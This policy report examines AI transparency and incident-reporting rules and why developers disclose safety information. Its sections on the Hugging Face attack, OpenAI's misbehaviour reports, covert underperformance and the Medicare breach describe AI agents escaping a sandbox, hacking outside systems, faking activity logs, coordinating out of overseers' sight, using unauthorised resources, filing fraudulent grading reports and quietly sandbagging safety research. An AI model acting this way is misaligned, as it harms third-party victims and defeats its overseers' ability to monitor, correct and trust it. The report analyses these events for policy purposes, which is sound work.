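| Report on each model | At or before release | A summary, on the same condition | At or before release | At or before release, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Audit | None | None | None | Annual audit report, with redactions, and a summary |
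| **For the regulator** | | | | |
| Framework and model report | No separate version | Full versions to the AI Office | No separate version | No separate version |
| Internal use | Summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Part of the model report | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
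| Ownership and contacts | None | None | Statement every two years | Statement every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A regulator can receive details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. The EU relies most heavily on this kind of confidential reporting. A signatory gives the AI Office its full framework and a detailed report on each model, while the public may see only summaries. In the three American states, developers publish the main documents, though they can redact parts, and give the regulator short confidential reports on matters those documents leave out.

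Because the filings are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether companies are submitting them. Even Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for SB 53, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, Mission Local reported.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the state law's framework and transparency rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, a developer must publish a summary and a copy with any permitted redactions. New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further reporting rules. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power, so most improvements to SB 53 need a new law.

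A company that operates in all three states can use much of the same material for each, because most of the wording is identical. It will have to organise its incident reporting around the 72-hour deadline, which makes California's 15-day deadline less important in practice from January 2027.

### Voluntary reports to the OECD

Companies can also answer a common questionnaire on their practices. It is based on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 governments agreed on in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened the questionnaire in February 2025 and publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

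The questionnaire has seven parts. Some, such as those on risk assessment and governance, overlap with California's SB 53. Others cover topics that SB 53 does not, including how a company labels AI-generated content and what it does to make AI benefit society.

These reports describe an organisation's general practice, so they are a poor source on any particular model. A reader could learn from a report that a company tests for biological risks before release, but would need the system card to find out how its latest model scored. No government penalises a company for giving vague answers or not taking part.

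### Reading a system card against the law

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how one company applied the statute's general wording.

| SB 53 requirement | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| A way to contact the developer | Included |
| Kinds of output | Text only |
| Restrictions on use | Included |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Tests against the thresholds in its own frameworks, including one for known chemical and biological weapons |
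| Results | 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where it treats anything above 0.80 as notable; the model may cross the threshold |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | Anthropic ran most of the tests itself |
| Other steps under the framework | Conversation filters and protection against theft of the model |

Anthropic disclosed more than SB 53 requires. It published the model's scores on virology tasks, although the law requires only summaries and a statement that the model performed strongly would have been enough. It also gave the 0.80 threshold, which lets readers see that one of the results was only just notable. Finally, it explained whether the new model changed its latest company-wide risk report, which the law did not require.

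SB 53 doesn't require much of the information a sceptical reader would most want. Anthropic chose the tests and the 0.80 cutoff, and the law doesn't require developers to justify either choice. For the higher threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic had to summarise the result, but it didn't have to say how uncertain it was or what evidence would have changed its mind. One accurate sentence about outside evaluators' involvement could be enough to meet the requirement on outside testing.

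### The attack on Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only internet access was through an internal service that fetched software packages.

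The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They then moved from computer to computer in OpenAI's research network until they found one connected to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test.

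Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, reported more details in late August. According to Mission Local's account of their report, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (copies of the models working without step-by-step human direction) left notes for one another on a message board they had found. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

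### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under certain conditions.

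Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only category that could apply. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the final text, amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", so an earlier version of the bill was broader.

An event counts as a deception incident only if the model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena checked whether the hack met each part of this definition and found the answer unclear every time. They noted that the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

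Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood later published their finding about the faked logs. This strengthened the argument for reporting, because falsifying a record that the developer uses for monitoring is very nearly a clear example of what the statute describes.

The law excludes tests that a developer designs to draw out deception. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena also thought that the hack arguably fell outside the exclusion.

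The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena considered a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries to be far from an event that hurts more than 50 people. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents had done both on a small scale. A court could reasonably decide either way. The developer decides first whether an incident qualifies, though, and it may not know until it has investigated.

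A report to the state would have told the public very little anyway. OpenAI would have sent a date, a reason and a short description, all confidential. The attack might then have been counted in an anonymised total in the annual report in 2027. People learned about it because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and both companies chose to publish.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. The Code of Practice might have made a difference, because OpenAI has signed it and signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one is injured. Any such report would go to the AI Office, not to the public.

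Other parts of SB 53 could still apply. If OpenAI's framework promised controls on internal testing that the company did not have, California could seek a penalty for breaking the framework. Mission Local reports that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk, even before a critical safety incident occurs.

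States without such a law used older ones. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked it to preserve its records and stop this kind of test until it could show that it could run such tests safely.

### How lawmakers could widen incident reporting

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies should have to report an event if it would change how the government or the public understands a risk. An unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure could each be enough. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Under this test, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the hack.

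A wider definition would produce more reports, many of them about minor events. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports and make some of them anonymous. After a serious incident, a company could send a brief notice while still containing the problem and a full account later. Arnold and Llerena would also give agencies the power to ask follow-up questions. After the hack, for example, an agency could ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings.

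Their proposal is broader than the change OpenAI requested in August, which would not have covered agents that faked their logs but stayed inside OpenAI's network.

Information also has to reach someone who can act on it. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention internal-use summaries. New York explicitly lets its office share both. Arnold and Llerena think restrictions on sharing make little sense for internal models, which are the most likely to raise national security questions that a state agency may lack the expertise to judge.

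On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, in California's legislature. Mowshowitz writes in *RTFB* (2026) that the bill brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law that nobody has formally introduced, could supersede it. The draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

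### What developers could disclose about internal use

The model involved in the hack had no public report because the public could not use it. Three months earlier, in April 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues) had pointed out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a company must disclose about such models. The paper proposed 15 questions on four subjects: what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

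They would start with four questions that they consider useful and fairly cheap to answer:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most precise. If a company reported that experts reviewed 90% of changes in March and 40% in September, readers would know that its models were doing much more of the work unsupervised. Readers could not learn this from a general statement such as "We use human oversight."

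Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. System cards would be a convenient place for the information, but companies publish them only when releasing a model and may leave out internal work unrelated to the release. A separate periodic report would cover all internal use. Large developers already have to send California a summary about every three months, so they could publish an edited version with little extra work.

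Companies have reasons to hold some of this back. Details of how they monitor their models could help an attacker, or a model trying to avoid detection. News that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might push its competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They accept that this won't help a company whose practices are simply poor, because a regulator might object to those practices too.

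The Hugging Face attack shows a gap in their list. They say that information about recent incidents would help outsiders judge how often things go wrong, but none of their 15 questions asks for it. They also define an internally deployed model by the work it does for the company, such as writing code or generating training data. That definition doesn't clearly cover a model that is only being tested, as OpenAI's models were when they escaped.

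Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could embarrass a company if the truth came out. This deterrent depends on someone outside the company having evidence. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, but most of what happens inside a developer leaves no trace on anyone else's systems.

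## Why companies publish transparency reports

Anthropic published its model's virology scores in September 2026, and OpenAI listed its agents' misbehaviour on a public web page that autumn, though no law required either company to do so. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied why companies volunteer information that might count against them, and when they withhold it.

### Silence as bad news

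In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may end up revealing everything they know about their products, even when no law requires it. Suppose each AI company has a safety level v between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows its own v, so customers treat it according to the v they expect it to have.

If all the companies stay silent, customers expect a v of 50 from each of them. A company with a v of 80 would rather publish it than have customers assume 50, as would every other company above 50. Once those companies have published, customers know that the silent ones are below 50 and expect 25. Companies between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing, which lowers the expectation for the rest to 12.5. The process continues until only a company at 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

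The result depends on several assumptions:

- Publishing is free.
- Outsiders can verify what a company publishes, so it can hide its v but can't lie about it.
- Outsiders know that every company has measured its v.
- Everyone agrees that a higher v is better.
- Outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence.

Safety tests on frontier models don't meet these conditions well. Outsiders usually can't repeat a developer's tests, and the developer chooses which ones to run. SB 53's ban on materially false statements makes published results more credible, but a developer can still truthfully report results from an easy test. People also disagree about what counts as good news. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, it was reporting a danger, but a firm looking for flaws in its own software might have seen a reason to use the model.

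People may also be too trusting when others withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports a laboratory experiment that tested this. Some participants held a secret number, which they could reveal truthfully or withhold, and others guessed it. The guessers overestimated withheld numbers, so participants with low numbers gained by withholding them.

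### When publishing is expensive

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost. Let c be the cost of publishing, measured on the same scale as v, and let t be the threshold below which companies stay silent. A company at the threshold does equally well either way. It gets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it stays silent, because customers then group it with everyone between 0 and t, whose average is t/2. So t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

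If publishing costs 20, companies below 40 stay silent, and customers assume a silent company is at 20. A company at 70 publishes because it has 50 left after the cost, which is more than 20. A company at 35 would have only 15 left, so it stays silent even though it is much safer than customers assume. If the cost rises to 50, the threshold for publishing rises to 100 and no company publishes.

The main cost of reporting AI safety tests is probably what the report reveals, rather than the staff time needed to write it. A description of how a filter catches dangerous requests can help people bypass it, and detailed results can show competitors how a company works. Some developers that don't publish may therefore be fairly safe, but outsiders can't distinguish them from careless ones. A common format could help by reducing the cost of reporting. If the cost fell from 20 to 5, the threshold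 for publishing would fall from 40 to 10.

### When outsiders don't know who has tested

Ronald Dye (1985) examined what happens when outsiders aren't sure that a company has any information to disclose. Suppose that publishing is free, and that 100 of 200 companies have run a safety test and know their v. The other 100 haven't run it and can't prove that they haven't.

The 100 untested companies have nothing to publish, and their average v is 50. Among the tested companies, those below the threshold t also stay silent. There are t of them, with an average of t/2. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they expect the combined average from any silent company:

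(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

A company at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this average must equal t. Rearranging gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t is about 41.

A tested company with a v of 10 can therefore withhold its result, and customers will expect a v of 41 from it because they can't distinguish it from companies that never ran the test. This hurts the untested companies, since customers also expect 41 from them when their true average is 50.

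If a system card has no result for a test of whether the model would sabotage its developer's work, readers likewise can't know whether the developer skipped the test or disliked the result. The more common a test becomes, the harder it is to hide a bad result. If 90% of companies had run it, the threshold would fall to 24, and at 99% to 9. A rule that made every developer run a named test would thus put pressure on companies that don't report a result, even if it didn't require them to publish, but SB 53 doesn't name any tests.

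A duty to publish can also discourage testing. In Dye's example, a company that tests in private and publishes only good results can expect customers to treat it, on average, as a 59. If it never tests, they treat it as a 41. If a law made every tested company publish its result, both figures would become 50, and a company that had to pay for the test would do better not to test. Arnold and Llerena's concern about reporting duties that depend on "any assessment" is a version of this problem. A law can avoid it by requiring companies to test as well as to publish the results.

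### Customers and lawmakers

Business customers ask for some of the information in these reports. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications has to answer to regulators, so it will want to know how the model performs and how the developer handles incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on them. Developers that sell mainly to businesses have tended to score higher on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

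However, a developer can answer a customer's questions privately, under a confidentiality agreement, so customer demand is a better explanation for writing documents than for publishing them. Publishing saves work when thousands of customers ask the same thing, but most of them probably care more about reliability and privacy than about whether the model could help someone make a virus.

The simplest explanation for the basic content of large developers' reports is now that the law requires it. That doesn't explain why companies published safety frameworks before 2026, or why they include test scores beyond what the law requires.

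Some companies may publish reports hoping to head off stricter rules. The whole industry benefits if lawmakers hold back, but each company pays for its own reports, so every developer would prefer that the others do the work. The strategy partly failed in California, where legislators found voluntary reporting too inconsistent and made it compulsory. But they used the companies' frameworks as a model for SB 53, which was much milder than the vetoed SB 1047.

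### Staff and reputation

A reputation for safety can help a company hire scarce researchers. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. This is good evidence that a safety mission attracts staff, but it doesn't show that publishing long system cards does.

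The incentive may weaken as a company grows. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former employees told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A document is also least likely to satisfy the people who care most about safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns and joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

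Employees can also keep a company honest in its reports. Someone who saw the tests would know if the report was misleading, and SB 53 protects staff who report certain dangers. A company with many safety-minded employees therefore takes a larger risk when it publishes a false report.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". If that works, one developer's detailed report will make its rivals' reports look thin, and those companies will have to improve theirs. Safety frameworks spread in roughly this way after Anthropic published the first.

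But publishing a lot doesn't guarantee a good reputation among experts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, said many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Those critics object mainly to what Anthropic is building, so a fuller description of its tests won't address their main objection.

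### Investors and Anthropic's prospectus

Securities law creates a much stronger duty of candour than SB 53 does. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, which includes a prospectus describing the main risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company if the statement contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a material fact. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

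The sums involved are also far larger than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price removes $10 billion in value, although only some shareholders could claim their losses.

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, and that it might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at concealing their objectives.

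Length is a poor measure of candour because lawyers tend to list every risk. Leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary warning rarely does. The more informative passages are about events that have already happened. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

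Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The words "have been" matter legally because a federal appeals court held in 2021, in a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. Google had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data on its social network, but Alphabet's quarterly reports had not mentioned it. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. This kind of liability makes it expensive to stay silent about a known incident, a pressure that the silent companies Dye describes do not face.

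Before the filing, The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued that understating the danger would hurt the company, but that describing it as Anthropic's employees did would give plaintiffs' lawyers, hostile politicians and investors betting against its shares material to use against it.

Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In one sentence that supports this reading, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about existential risk. The sentence gives no probability, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

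In the filing, Anthropic told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons. In its September system card, it had concluded only that its new model may cross its threshold for such help. The two documents use different definitions, so Anthropic hadn't necessarily changed its mind. But the stronger wording fits a filing to investors, where the main legal danger is giving too little warning.

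Anthropic also told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). In Verrecchia's model, such a backlash would be part of the cost of publishing. The warnings clearly didn't prevent the sale, and they don't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, though its value has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Nobody can separate the warnings' effect on the price from everything else that moved it.

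### When a promise becomes evidence

Other people can use a company's published statements against it, as consumers did with executives' public remarks when they sued over the alleged slowdown pact. California can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which makes vague promises safer for the developer than precise ones.

Suppose one developer promises to give an outside evaluator 20 working days with every new frontier model, and another promises to "work with outside evaluators where appropriate". Both then give evaluators 12 days before their next launch. Only the first has broken its promise, although both did the same thing.

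In Verrecchia's model, this legal exposure adds to the cost of publishing. If it raises the cost from 20 to 30, the threshold rises from 40 to 60. But penalties for false statements also make true ones more believable, so a careful company gains more from publishing. Penalties for broken promises work less well, because a company can avoid them by promising less. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring a minimum level of detail.

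Companies can also choose wording that protects them. On its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. That phrase is accurate whether or not Anthropic has kept a given commitment yet.

### OpenAI's misbehaviour reports

Almost any of these incentives could explain why a company publishes good news, so bad news is a better test of them. OpenAI has published a lot of bad news since the summer of 2026.

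The first disclosures came after other people had discovered the incidents. Hugging Face announced the July break-in five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts found on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. It promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

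According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents and not just the "misalignment properties of our models". The distinction is useful because a system card, which describes how a model behaved in tests before its release, may have no obvious place for an incident during training or internal use.

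OpenAI published reports on six safety incidents on 16 September. These were the first reports under its new framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the latest additions. In one that OpenAI classed as critical, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. In the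 most recent incident on the page, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them. OpenAI did not learn of three of the four newest until August or September.

Dye's model fits this sequence well. Before July, outsiders had little reason to think OpenAI had a collection of such incidents, so staying silent did it no harm. After two public exposures, they knew its agents could cause trouble on other people's systems, and they would expect the company to search its records. An empty disclosure page would have looked suspicious. OpenAI had also asked California in August for stronger rules on monitoring and serious incidents, and publishing its own cases made that request more credible.

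OpenAI may also have published the reports out of concern about the risk. They include details that other developers can use, such as an automated grader's failure to consistently flag the hospital data break-in. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has argued that graders may have rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which would make cheating more likely to recur. OpenAI could have shown that it was being open without revealing a grader's mistakes. The reports also let it describe its fixes, such as blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

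### The study of covert underperformance

Outside pressure is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* on 4 November 2026. The study reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as research on improving AI capabilities. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company could not find the exact cause.

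No outsider appears to have exposed this problem first. The study was also commercially awkward, because customers could reasonably wonder whether the model holds back on their work.

Disclosing the problem may still have done OpenAI little harm, since few customers do AI safety research. OpenAI could also say that the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Employees had already seen the model abandon working solutions, which would have made the problem harder to keep secret.

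Even so, none of the commercial incentives gives OpenAI a strong reason to publish. It seems more plausible that the company wanted to warn other developers, or that its researchers wanted to publish their work. If so, OpenAI sometimes publishes damaging results voluntarily. The study can't show how often, because outsiders don't know how many unwelcome results OpenAI has withheld.

### The Medicare breach

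OpenAI was slower to tell Australia about a break-in at a government website. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The following dates come from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

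| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
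| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

OpenAI probably said nothing for the first 54 days because it didn't know about the breach. It recorded the incident after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and no incentive can get a company to disclose a breach it hasn't noticed. Better monitoring would have helped more than a stronger reporting rule.

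The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and the victim did not. Few of the usual incentives applied, since nobody had publicly accused OpenAI and customers had no reason to ask. California's 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, but the breach probably didn't meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Even if it had, the law would have required OpenAI to report it to California, not Australia.

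OpenAI eventually disclosed the breach, apparently before anyone else had found it, so the company doesn't seem to have planned to hide it permanently. It sent the email five days after promising a disclosure framework and six days before publishing the first reports under that framework. The upcoming publication may have prompted the email, though the dates alone can't prove that.

The form of the message also caused delay. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" to an address that Services Australia uses for public tip-offs, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other organisations' software. The Medicare email resembled such a report, with a technical description and an offer of evidence, but it also disclosed that the model had used the flaw to read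 parts of internal files and create a test file on the server. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

A company whose agent has exploited a flaw in someone else's software may face an investigation or a claim for damages, so its lawyers will prefer language that suggests it only found the flaw, which would have been a favour to the software's owner. That could explain the wording, but so could a security team following its normal routine.

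The delay damaged OpenAI's reputation and probably made regulation more likely. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and said the company had taken too long to reveal it. According to Information Age, the incident has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

The incentives to publish a list of incidents don't ensure that companies tell victims promptly. A public list can improve a company's reputation without naming the organisation its model attacked, as in the hospital data case. Telling that organisation directly brings less public credit and more legal risk. A rule that gave developers 72 hours to notify the victim after discovering a breach would have required OpenAI to contact Services Australia by 15 August.

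## What has been measured about company disclosure

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how open AI companies are in general, which a single case like the Medicare breach can't show. They compared what companies publish with a checklist, or with what the same companies published earlier. These studies mostly measure disclosure, meaning whether a company has published something. Accuracy (whether the published statement is true) and compliance (whether the company did what it promised) are much harder to study from outside.

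The imaginary developer promised evaluators 20 working days and gave them 12. Its next system card would be inaccurate if it said they had 20, but reporting 12 accurately wouldn't mean the developer had complied. A researcher who checks only whether the card gives the length of the testing would award a point in both cases.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

One such checklist is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its third edition, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough detail. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens once people use it.

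In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 developers to each write a report covering all the indicators, and seven agreed. The researchers used public sources to write reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI. An AI agent helped them search, and for each of the six companies it found public details that they had missed on 8 to 17 indicators.

Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its provisional scores and had a week to begin contesting them. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some companies disclosed new information because of the index.

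A developer can earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. If it trained its model on another company's computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the company that does know. It can usually also earn the point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

The scoring procedure has no step for checking whether an answer is true. IBM, for example, reported that its model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing. The scorers could judge whether that answer was complete, but they would have needed IBM's accounts to confirm it.

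### The 2025 scores

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The paper's abstract gives the 2025 score as 40, while the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds it to 41. The table lists the 13 companies and their points on the five indicators about risks.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Risks (of 5) | Who wrote the report | Main customers |
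|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | Company | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | Company | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | Company | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | Researchers | Both |
| Google | 41 | 1 | Company | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | Company | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | Company | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | Researchers | Both |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | Company | Consumers |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | Researchers | Both |
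| Mistral | 18 | 0 | Researchers | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Researchers | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | Researchers | Both |

A company's total score is a poor measure of how much it discloses about safety. Writer scored more than twice as high as OpenAI overall but earned fewer points on risks. All the indicators have equal weight, so a company gains as much by disclosing its water use in training as by publishing its risk test results.

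Companies disclosed much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM provided the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model scored well because its training data contained the answers.

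### Why the yearly averages are hard to compare

The fall from 58 to about 41 may overstate any decline in openness, because the researchers changed most of the indicators between the two editions. They left nine unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Some of the adapted indicators were harder to meet. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point with any clear description of a few of its model's abilities, even one as vague as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

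The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to it in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years lost five or six points on average, so most of the 17-point fall comes from the change in companies. The harder indicators may explain part of the nine companies' loss.

The average also combines very different results for individual companies. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

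Scores also vary with who writes the report. In 2023 the researchers used only public information, while in 2024 every company wrote its own report and could add unpublished information. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think this is partly because a company's staff can supply facts that outsiders can't find, and partly because less open companies are less likely to take part. Mistral wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which could explain some of the fall in its score. Meta wrote one in both years, so the fall in its score must have other causes.

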